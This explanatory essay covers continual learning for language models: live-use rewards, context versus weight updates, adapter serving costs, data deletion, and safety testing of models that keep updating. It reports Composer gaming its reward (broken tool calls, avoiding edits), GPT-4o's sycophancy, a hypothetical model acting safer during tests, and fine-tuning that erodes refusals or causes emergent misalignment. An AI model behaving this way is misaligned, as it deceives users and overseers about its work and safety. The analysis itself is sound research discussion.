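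Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made a broken tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as failures.

A subtler problem came from the reward for edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward of zero for showing nothing was deliberate and useful, but a similar feature in Composer let the agent avoid work that users had asked it to do.

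Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from users than from a benchmark, because people trying to get work done will object. Users probably will object to broken requests and endless questions, but the argument is weaker when they enjoy the behaviour that the reward has encouraged.

### When users liked the wrong thing

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update that finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

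The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI ran before release checked for sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased users without helping them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

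The episode is good evidence that ratings can mislead, but it isn't clear how much of the damage they caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI collected the ratings, trained a new version of GPT-4o, tested it and released it to everyone. The weights were frozen both before and after the release, so the model was not learning continuously from its users.

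Because OpenAI had shipped the change as a batch update, it had a clear version to return to. The company monitored the model for about two days before deciding that something was wrong, and took another day to restore the old one. If it had been releasing a new checkpoint every five hours, nine or ten more updates would have gone out during those two days, each trained partly on the reactions of people who enjoyed the flattery.

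People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an earlier warning. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. In some of these, it only repeated text at users' request. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness in the system but never published a full account of how Tay worked, so it is unclear whether Tay's weights changed at all that day, and the episode is weak evidence about modern language models. Deliberate attempts to corrupt a model that does learn from its users are a separate problem, which concerns how developers test and reverse updates.

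### Which jobs give a usable signal

Autocomplete is close to an ideal case for learning from live use. The user responds within seconds, can judge the suggestion by looking at it, and has to keep working with the code. Cursor handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, enough to average out the noise from users who were interrupted. Coding agents are somewhat harder to train this way, but programs can run the code to check it, and edits that survive for a while are probably useful.

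Patel's podcast offers much less to learn from. A clip's success may not be clear for days, and it depends on the guest, the title and what else people were watching. Patel could say what he dislikes about a clip, which would suit SDPO, but his opinion is only a rough guide to what his audience will enjoy. Medical and legal advice is even harder to learn from, because users ask for it when they can't judge the answer themselves.

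As agents take on longer jobs, they will also hear from users less often. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be clearer, because users will be judging finished work. But if a job takes six hours and fails, a single verdict at the end doesn't show which of several hundred decisions was wrong. Written comments could help, if users are willing to write them.

Volume is a further difficulty for anyone who wants a model that learns one company's ways. Jackson and colleagues say that live rewards are noisy and that they need large batches to make progress. Even checking whether an update has helped takes many examples. A standard approximation for the number needed with each version is:

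n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the usual success rate and d is the improvement to detect. If users keep 70% of an agent's edits and an update raises that rate by a relative 2.28%, to about 71.6%, detecting the improvement takes roughly 13,000 edits from each version. A company that produces 50 edits a day would need well over a year to compare two versions. Cursor can do it quickly because it pools data from all its users, except those whose data it has promised not to train on.

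Pooling experience across users works for habits that most of them share, but not for a rule specific to one company, such as how it tests payments. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. These would avoid conflicts between customers' preferences, but each version would have far less experience to learn from, so it would have to rely more on explicit corrections than on counting what users accept.

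## Direct comparisons of context and weight updates

A company that has collected a few hundred corrections can train a model on them or put them in the model's context. Most studies don't show which would work better, because each tests only one method, with its own tasks and kind of feedback. A few recent studies give the same model similar experience both ways. Context did better in the broadest of them, but training did clearly better in some narrower tests.

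### The same tasks through both channels

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues at UC San Diego and Apple published the most careful comparison so far. They had the open model Qwen3.5-9B work through 109 tasks in four environments, with one kind of work in each. It fixed reported bugs in xarray, a Python library; managed files by writing code for simulated apps; measured temperatures in a text-based laboratory; and repaired faulty queries to a financial database. An agent that remembers how the code is organized, or which commands an app accepts, should do better on later tasks in the same environment.

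The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them. It then made one or two more rounds of unscored attempts, which added to its experience. A method could therefore raise the score only by carrying over what the agent had learned from earlier tasks. The researchers tested each method in every environment with five different task orders.

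In the context condition, software placed full records of earlier attempts before the new task, including the environment's responses and whether each attempt succeeded. The context had room for about 76,000 tokens of these records. The best of four selection policies kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the space ran out. In the weight condition, training updated an adapter after every round and kept it for the rest of the stream. Training used either GRPO, which favours attempts that scored better than others at the same task, or SDPO, which trains the model towards the judgments it makes after seeing feedback. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

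| Method | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best context policy | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| The same policy with SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| The same policy with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

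Even the worst context policy, which also included failed attempts, averaged 43.5%, well above GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to the best policy raised the average by 2.2 points. It helped in four of the five task orders, but more than half of the total gain came from one of them. GRPO helped more when the context was less well chosen, raising the worst policy's average to 49.8%.

Some of the benefit of context may have had little to do with knowledge of a particular environment. The xarray records were so long that the worst policy ran out of space at about the fourth task and held only three earlier tasks at the end, but it still raised success on xarray from 13.4% to 35.6%. In a separate test, records from each of the other three environments also improved the agent's results on xarray. Without records, the agent often ran out of turns before it submitted anything, and context made this much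 less common. So a few examples of finished work may have helped more than anything they contained about xarray, which is useful but different from building up expertise over months.

The database is the only case in the table where GRPO alone outperformed the best context policy. The 0.4-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either score, so the two effectively tied. The database also had the longest stream, with 44 tasks, about twice as many as any other. Weight updates might catch up over longer streams, but the agents' behaviour suggests another explanation.

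### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Agents wasted less effort when they had records in their context. They searched the xarray code less, looked around the laboratory less, and almost stopped reading the apps' documentation. Agents trained with GRPO alone succeeded more often than untrained agents but looked things up about as much.

But the agents with records also skipped steps that the new task required. In the database environment, an agent can run a query to test its answer before submitting it. As records accumulated, agents increasingly submitted answers without running any query. A record can show how the tables are organized, but the agent still has to run a new query to check whether it is correct. In the company's payment tests, the equivalent mistake would be remembering to use the shared database but forgetting to run the test.

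Adding GRPO partly restored the checks. Under the policy the researchers examined most closely, agents with both channels ran fewer database queries at first, then returned towards the untrained agent's level. In the other environments, their lookups stayed reduced. In one app task, the agent had to divide a $119 electricity bill among four people and request payment from three roommates. With context alone, one attempt requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. With GRPO added, an attempt requested the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. All 16 attempts at this task succeeded with GRPO, compared with 10 without it.

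This makes sense because GRPO makes failed attempts that skipped a check less likely, while a record of a successful shortcut only makes another shortcut more likely. SDPO didn't restore the checks consistently. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that SDPO's teacher also relies on the context and so might reinforce the same shortcuts, but they haven't tested this. They also note that their measurements don't prove that the extra checks caused the extra successes.

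One experiment tested what the weights had stored by removing either the adapter or the records from agents that had used both. On xarray, one agent solved 43.8% of tasks with both, 32.1% with only its adapter and 23.6% with only its records. On the app tasks, an agent with only its adapter did worse than the untrained model. The agents had already attempted all these tasks, so they may have remembered particular solutions.

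### Full records compared with memory systems

Mirtaheri and colleagues used full records partly because of an earlier result about memory from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which tested frontier models on six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, poker and finding free radio channels. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and earns more for using fewer exploratory queries. It has to discover, for example, that the database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

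The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each system achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without)/(maximum score − score without)

If a model scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 25%. The best system achieved a gain of roughly 25%.

| Model | What it carried forward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
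| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | History with compaction, in Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Extracted memories, retrieved by Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook of lessons, kept by ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |
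| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own notepad | 9.4% | $13.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. In their results, it outperformed ACE, and the notepad with two of the three models. But Mem0 matched full history, and Gemini did slightly better with its notepad. The margins of error are also wide, about ±9 points for GPT-5.4 with full history. A safer conclusion is that elaborate memory systems often add cost without improving on full history. *MemoryBench* (2025), which used simulated users, also found that existing memory systems made poor use of feedback.

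Keeping the record doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Models often held on to early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them. When the environment changed, GPT-5.4 with full history seemed to carry almost nothing over to the next task, and most of its gain came from learning the new conditions. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most but was slower to learn new information. These failures leave plenty of room for improvement, but Asawa and colleagues didn't test any methods that change the weights, so their results don't show whether training would do better.

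### Using a fact in a new way

Context seems to have an advantage over weight updates when a task requires a model to use information differently from the way it first appeared. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't already know. The model either trained on these facts or had them in its context, then answered questions that required some inference.

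The clearest difference was in reversals. One set of facts describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model almost always chose the wrong name when given a description. It tended to choose names it had been trained to produce in other examples. When the same sentences were in its context instead, it was nearly always right. Similarly, an assistant trained on "payment tests use the shared database" might fail to identify which tests use the shared database.

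Context also did much better on simple logic. From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", a model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Training produced correct conclusions only to a limited extent. On a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories, context had a moderate advantage, which almost disappeared when the model had to infer everything about a category from a single fact. Training also worked better for reversals in this set, perhaps because related facts offered other ways to reach the answer.

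However, the weights could store the missing conclusions if the training data included them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the facts in its context and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training data. Training on this expanded data matched or outperformed putting the facts in context in many of the tests. This agrees with SEAL's results and helps explain why plain records work well in context but poorly as training data. A model with a record in its context can draw the conclusion it needs when a question arrives, whereas training requires someone to anticipate the question, or at least have the model write down enough conclusions beforehand.

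*Latent learning* (2025) draws a parallel with the brain, suggesting that memories of particular episodes let a learner reuse an experience flexibly, while gradual learning stays closer to the task or format in which the experience occurred. On this view, neither channel can replace the other.

### Where training does better

The strongest result for weight updates comes from the CLaaS experiment by Fallah and colleagues, in which a model had to keep following its rules while an attacker tried to make it break them. Training with SDPO nearly tripled the model's success rate, while putting earlier feedback in the context didn't help.

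Training may have worked better here because the task depends more on consistent behavior than on knowledge, since the model already had the rules and needed to keep following them under pressure. The attacker also adapted as the defender improved, so records of old attacks could become less relevant. And the model was Qwen3-8B, which is older than the one Mirtaheri and colleagues used and may be worse at learning from a long context.

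The two studies' results differ even more sharply for SDPO, which was by far the best method in one and slightly worse than no learning in the other. The quality of the feedback could account for much of this, because SDPO depends on explanations and may do poorly without good ones. The CLaaS teacher received sound general advice about attacks. In the four environments, the teacher usually saw either a successful attempt or a brief report, such as the number of tests passed.

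Training also did better in some of the experiments described earlier. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on ten examples worked better than only putting them in the context, and on Frozen Lake a small model did somewhat better after training on its lessons than when it only read them. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, arguing that context alone typically can't match the gains from training. Their method adjusts the text in the context quickly and the weights slowly. On reasoning tasks, it needed as little as a third of the data that reinforcement learning alone required, and it reached a higher final level of performance. When the tasks changed, it kept learning while reinforcement learning alone stalled. This fits with the combined result from UC San Diego and Apple. If the context can hold whatever is specific to a task, the weights don't need to change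 as much.

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B and concluded that changing prompts alone was insufficient in most of their settings. Their agents learned in stages, mostly from prepared data rather than from their own attempts. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, and then to answer biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the best versions, raised the model's financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only the model trained with a form of self-distillation, in which its previous version served as the teacher, finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

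A program that keeps rewriting text can evidently cause something like catastrophic forgetting. But a company could easily save the financial instructions in one file and the biology instructions in another, and load whichever it needs. The experiment didn't include this option.

Another of their tests used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Some methods appeared to learn the changes at the expense of facts that had stayed the same. Self-distillation did especially badly, with its score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This trade-off disappeared when the researchers removed cosmetic edits from the data and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this version, ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation neither learned the new facts nor lowered scores on the unchanged ones. GRPO scored about 0.22 on changes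 from the final month, compared with 0.17 without training. This gain is small, and although retrieval suits the task well, the researchers tested no method that searched a store of the new facts.

In the third setting, the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. After training on successive years of reports, self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, while the rewritten prompts did worse on later years than on earlier ones. But each year had only 50 test reports, and random guessing would score at least 62% on 50 reports about 6% of the time.

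In the last setting, agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's work raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40%. Both the playbook and fine-tuning can help, but these results don't show which helps more, because the models and the training material differed.

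The main weakness of Harrington and colleagues' case against context is that they tested edited prompts and playbooks but never gave the model the full records. In Asawa and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 gained less than half as much from an ACE playbook as from its full history. Better context methods might therefore have changed the outcome in some of Harrington and colleagues' settings.

### What could change the ranking

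These studies cover days or weeks of work at most. An agent doing ten tasks a day would finish the database stream in less than a week. Mirtaheri and colleagues also ran two longer streams, one of 32 tasks on another Python library and one of 64 tasks on another database, each in only one order. Context with GRPO was again the best of the six methods they tried. Adding GRPO to context gained 6.4 and 4.3 points, compared with average gains of 4.2 and 3.6 on the shorter streams from the same two benchmarks. This is at most weak evidence that training becomes more valuable with time. Nobody has published a comparison over thousands of tasks, and forgetting could get worse over a stream that long.

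Whether weight updates still help once the context window is full has been only partly tested. On xarray, under the policy that included records of failures and stopped adding records when the space ran out, the space was full by the fifth task. Over the remaining tasks, GRPO raised success from 39.2% to 43.5%. When the software instead replaced old records with new ones, GRPO made no clear difference. The researchers didn't run a version that stopped training when the space filled up, so the gain under the first policy may come from earlier updates. A million-token window would hold about 13 times as many records and take longer to fill, but a model may get worse at using them. Lampinen and colleagues gave their model only an eighth of the documents in their largest sets, partly because longer contexts caused interference.

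A stronger base model could help with either context or weight updates, since it should learn better from records and the same ability would help SDPO's teacher. But more capable models don't reliably make better use of experience. In Asawa and colleagues' tests with full history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash. None of these studies updated a frontier model's weights, so they lack the comparison most relevant to this question.

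Better update rules could plausibly reverse the ranking. Choosing between GRPO and SDPO changed the average by 10 points in one study, and SDPO's results varied widely between studies. Mirtaheri and colleagues used only one set of training settings for each rule, and they trained on raw attempts without the written lessons or inferences that made a large difference elsewhere. Context methods could improve too, since they also left out summaries and retrieval.

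Context and weight updates have rarely been compared at equal compute. For each task in the four environments, GRPO used 32 attempts and eight update steps, while SDPO used 48 attempts and three update steps. The context condition also used 32 attempts but did no training. Harrington and colleagues set a fixed budget for each stage, but this allowed the main training methods only about 16 update steps, which may be too few for a model to learn much. It is also unclear how to define an equal budget. Records add compute to every later task, so a comparison that stops after 40 tasks counts most of the compute used for training but only a small part of the compute that training might save.

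## The cost of serving weights that differ by user or by hour

Even if training the weights worked better than supplying information in context on every test, a provider would still have to serve the trained weights. Serving is cheap today largely because all users share the same weights.

### One copy for everybody

To produce a token, a processor normally has to read all of a model's weights from memory. A model with 9 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 18 gigabytes (GB). A processor that reads 3,000 GB a second needs 6 milliseconds to read them once, and most of its arithmetic units are idle during that time. Providers therefore combine requests from many users into a batch. The processor reads the weights once and applies them to every request, so 100 users can each get a token in little more time than one user would.

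If each of those 100 users had a private copy of the model, the processor would have to read 1,800 GB to produce the same 100 tokens, which would take 0.6 seconds. It also couldn't hold all the copies, since Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, has 80 GB of memory, enough for four.

Shared weights also let providers reuse computation. A transformer calculates keys and values for each token in a prompt and needs them again for every later token. OpenAI saves these results and reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same text, according to its guide to prompt caching. On most of its recent models, saving costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reuse costs 0.1 times. Processing the same long opening in ten requests then costs 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of ten times. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists even lower reuse prices for some newer models,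 at 0.05 times the input price for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times for Claude Fable 5.2.

The weights determine the keys and values, so a cache made with one set of weights is wrong for another, even if the text is identical.

### A million private models

Adapters make private weights much smaller. Suppose the 9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with seven 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. A rank-32 adapter adds 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 weights for each matrix, or about 59 million in all. At two bytes each, they take up 117 megabytes (MB).

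For a million users, full copies would need 18 petabytes and adapters would need 117 terabytes, less than 1% as much. This calculation is simplified, because some matrices in real models aren't square. But the adapters would fit on about six 20-terabyte hard drives, compared with 900 for the full copies, so storing them would hardly be an obstacle.

Training separate weights for each user might be affordable. If each user's nightly update took one minute on one processor, updating a million users' weights would keep about 700 processors busy all day. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $1 per user per month. Updating a frontier model would cost far more, and the provider would also have to retest a million different models.

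The harder problem is having the right adapter in the processor's memory when a request arrives. After loading the base model, an H100 would have 62 GB left, which would be enough for about 530 of these adapters, but the caches also need that space. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how a request has to wait if its adapter isn't in memory and there is no room to load it. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) cites work showing that rapidly swapping adapters can nearly halt a whole system when demand for cache space peaks.

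### Many adapters in one batch

Users with different adapters can still share a batch. For a user with adapter i, each adapted matrix produces:

output = Wx + BᵢAᵢx

The processor calculates Wx for the whole batch, since all requests share W. It then groups the requests by adapter, calculates BᵢAᵢx for each group, and adds the results. The second step takes far less arithmetic, but the processor must fetch many small matrices from memory.

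*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used serving program, by raising the number of adapters from 8 to 128 while keeping the batch at 256 requests. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the time for each token rose from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds, which would slow each user's output from about 28 tokens a second to about 12.

Much of this delay was avoidable. The standard software allocated blocks of work to each adapter as if all 256 requests might use it. An adapter with ten requests needed one block but got sixteen, so the other fifteen started with nothing to do. Matching the number of blocks to the actual requests multiplied throughput by 2.4 without changing what the adapters computed. The researchers raised this to 3.0 by switching off adapters partway through many answers, but that reduced accuracy by an average of 2.9%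 across the two models they tested.

These measurements suggest that a provider can serve a few hundred adapters at a tolerable cost, but they are little evidence that it could serve a million. The test used small models and copies of only four trained adapters, although the software treated each copy as separate. Real traffic could be easier to handle than the test's main workload, because popular adapters would stay in memory and serve several requests at once. The provider could also give a customer with enough traffic its own servers and merge the adapter into the base weights there. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a merged adapter adds no delay.

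### Caches that no longer match

When agents use separate adapters, their duplicated caches can take up more memory than the adapters themselves. *ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) gives the example of 16 agents that read the same 32,000-token text with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With different adapters, each agent needs its own 4-GB cache, about 34 times the size of the adapter in the earlier example, for a total of 64 GB. In the paper's tests, throughput fell by about 90% when the number of groups of agents, each with its own adapters, rose from one to eight.

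Storing one large cache for the base model and a small correction for each adapter reduced the 64 GB to about 5 GB. This is an approximation, because an adapter in one layer changes the input to all later layers. It lowered accuracy by 1.6% on a tool-use test, compared with 21% when agents simply used each other's caches. Another approach is to apply the adapter only after the shared text, so the base model's cache remains valid.

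This duplication matters only for text that several users share, such as standing instructions, tool descriptions and company documents. Employees could keep sharing caches of that text if the whole company used one adapter, but not if each employee had a separate one. Designs such as Titans would need separate weights for every session.

Each update to weights that all users share makes existing caches out of date. In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated an adapter on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 32 updates, the model's score on questions about a set of documents rose from 7.1% to 16.4% when it reprocessed the documents, but was 7.0% when it used the cache from before the updates. After four or fewer updates, the old cache made little difference to the model's predictions. In a separate test, recalculating an average of 5.4% of the layers after each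 update recovered most of the lost accuracy.

How much this costs depends on how often updates arrive. Suppose a request with the same long opening comes in every 20 seconds, and the provider has to save a new cache after each update. At OpenAI's usual rates, the average cost of processing the opening would be:

| Time between updates | Requests per saved cache | Average cost, relative to normal input |
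|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 900 | 0.101 |
| 1 hour | 180 | 0.106 |
| 1 minute | 3 | 0.483 |

Cursor's five-hour cycle therefore loses almost none of the benefit of caching, and an hourly cycle would lose very little. Long sessions are the main exception. If an agent had accumulated 500,000 tokens of context on Claude Opus 5.5, rereading them from the cache would cost $0.10, but processing them again would cost at least $2. The provider could let such sessions finish on the old weights, but it would then have to serve two versions at once.

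### Rereading a handbook or training on it

If training and context worked equally well, training would pay for itself after this number of requests:

N = T/(c − s)

Here T is the cost of preparing the data, training and retesting, c is the cost per request of rereading the text, and s is any extra charge per request for using the adapted model. If s is larger than c, training never pays for itself.

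The table uses the earlier example of a 50,000-token handbook that goes into 1,000 requests a day, at Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5. It assumes that the requests arrive over an eight-hour working day and that the company saves the text again every hour. T is an assumed $5,000, and s is zero.

| Text included in each request | Cost per working day | Working days to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
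| 50,000 tokens, cached | $13 | 381 |
| 50,000 tokens, not cached | $200 | 25 |
| 500,000 tokens, cached | $131 | 38 |
| 500,000 tokens, not cached | $2,000 | 2.5 |

Caching delays the break-even point for the handbook from 25 working days to about a year and a half. The adapter might not last that long, because it works only with its own base model. For example, OpenAI will retire the original GPT-5 snapshot 16 months after releasing it.

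The charge for using adapted weights can matter even more. When GPT-4o was current, OpenAI charged 50% more per token for fine-tuned versions of it, and double the base price for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini. Suppose each request also contains 2,000 other input tokens and produces 1,000 output tokens, which together cost $0.028. A 50% surcharge would add $0.014, slightly more than the $0.013 it costs to reread the cached handbook, so the company would never recover its $5,000. A customer has to compare these prices, not the provider's own costs.

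The case for training is stronger for agents than in this example, because an agent may call the model dozens of times for a single task and reread its context each time. Agents also tend to reuse their caches well. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports that in a test of ACE playbooks, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut input costs by 82.6%. Other workloads reuse much less of the cache. *Memory as a cache* (2026) cites a study of production traffic in which only 8% of requests could reuse a prefix.

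Frequent changes to the text also reduce the savings. If software rewrites a note at the start of the prompt, the model has to reprocess everything after it, so putting the handbook first and the changing notes last reduces computation. Retrieval can also reduce c by including only the relevant pages.

Training costs also depend on the amount of text. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) reports that training a model to absorb its context takes longer as the context grows, although reusing stored computation made training 8.4 times as fast for a text of 4,000 tokens. For most companies, engineers' time and retesting would probably cost more than the computation.

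So training is most likely to save money for a customer with heavy traffic, long material that rarely changes, and poor cache reuse. The calculation also assumes that the trained model performs as well as one with the handbook in its context. If context works better, as it did in the broadest direct comparison, the company would be paying for training and losing accuracy. But if training made the model better at the job, the improvement could easily be worth more than the $13 a day saved on rereading.

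### Whose experience goes into the weights

Developers can't train on everything their models process. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, but by default they did not train on data from business customers or from companies that called their models directly. Shared updates would therefore rely mostly on data from consumers and from businesses that agreed to take part, and would exclude much of the specialized work that Patel wants models to learn from. A private adapter avoids this problem because the company that supplies the data is also the one that benefits.

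Businesses have good reason to refuse. A model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them, so a shared update could reveal one customer's unreleased product name to another. The update could also spread a method without repeating any text. If a bank's analysts spent months correcting a model's approach to pricing loans, the next version might make the improved approach available to a competitor. A filter that removed names and account numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the method is what the developer wants the model to learn.

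Cached context can leak too. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns of attacks that extract prompts from caches shared between customers. OpenAI describes a simpler attack, in which someone submits likely prompts and checks for cache hits to learn whether another user has already sent them. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* states that only members of the same organization can access a shared cache. Separating caches makes them less efficient but prevents these leaks between customers. A provider can't separate customers' contributions to shared weights in the same way.

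Separate adapters keep customers apart, but some methods of compressing the adapters partly undo this. A provider can save memory by storing one copy of the features that many adapters share. *Pin Once, Swap Light* points out that these features come directly from private adapters, and that the provider has to recalculate them when it adds or removes a user.

Deleting one person's data is simple if it is only in their own notes or adapter. If someone leaves an organization and their data has to be removed from its adapter, the provider would have to retrain the adapter without that data, which is feasible if the provider has kept the rest of the training data.

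With shared weights, reversing the update that used the person's data isn't enough, because later updates started from the weights it produced. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.25. Alice's data has the loss (w − 4)², so one gradient step on it moves the weight to 2. Bob's data has the loss (w − 6)², and a step on it then moves the weight to 4. Subtracting Alice's change of 2 would leave the weight at 2. But if the model had never trained on her data, Bob's would have moved the weight from 0 to 3. His update was smaller because hers had already moved the weight in the same direction.

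The reliable way to remove Alice's data is to return to the checkpoint from before the model trained on it and repeat every later update without it. After six months of daily updates, that would mean about 180 rounds of training. A developer could handle deletion requests in batches, but the model would still contain the data until the next batch was finished. More frequent updates would add more rounds to repeat.

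### What a provider would choose

On serving costs alone, shared updates every few hours or days have a clear advantage. Requests from all users can still be batched together, caches remain useful, and the developer can spread the cost of each round of training and testing over all its customers. Jackson and colleagues have shown that this is practical for Composer. The stronger objections to shared updates are that many valuable customers won't contribute data and that the developer can't cleanly remove what the others contributed.

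Private adapters make sense for some organizations. A large company can generate enough traffic to keep its adapter in memory, its employees can share caches, and its data stays out of other customers' models. An adapter for every person is harder to justify, since a few thousand tokens of notes take almost no compute to reread and are easy to correct or delete.

Falling prices for cached text also make notes more attractive for organizations. At Fable 5.2's discount of 97.5%, a company could include a 50,000-token handbook in 100 requests for about $1, plus the cost of saving it. OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and one customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that this was "a way to save money", which is consistent with these prices. Few customers would pay for private weights just to avoid including a handbook in each request, so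 providers would have to show that the adapted model does better work.

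## Testing, reversing and regulating a model that keeps changing

An update that improves a model can also change how it behaves, so somebody has to test the model again. If the weights are frozen, a developer tests the model once per release. A model that learns in use might need new tests every few hours, and when an update turns out badly, somebody has to find that update and undo it.

### What a safety test covers

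Suppose testers put 1,000 dangerous requests to a model and it refuses 990 of them. To conclude that it will refuse about 99% of such requests in use, they have to assume that users' requests resemble theirs and that users are talking to the same model. The first assumption is always uncertain. The second mostly holds when the weights are frozen, but not when they are updated online. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls the tested model M and the successive versions that users encounter M′, M″ and M‴.

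The Initiative describes how its imaginary CodeBot could stop behaving as it did in testing, even if no one attacks it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws than it was when tested. Other users object, usually with good reason, when it refuses a request, and because it learns from their satisfaction, it refuses less and less. It might also learn to recognize the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behave more carefully during tests than elsewhere.

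These are thought experiments, but some practical evidence supports the one about refusals. Cursor and OpenAI both found that their models moved towards whatever the reward measured. A model's refusals are also stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so ordinary forgetting can erode them.

Testing every version would catch much of this. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions, detecting a fall in refusals from 99% to 98% takes about 2,400 requests per version, which is easy to automate. Expert testing is much slower. If a model were updated every five hours, as in Cursor's cycle, a team that spent a week trying to get its help with a biological weapon would be testing about 34 different versions. If the developer also trained on the team's conversations, the model could learn to pass the test without becoming safer. The developer can avoid this by giving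 testers a separate frozen copy, but their results would then describe a version that users no longer had.

### How small updates change behaviour

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. The same effect may partly explain Llama's more recent large losses after supervised training.

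In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

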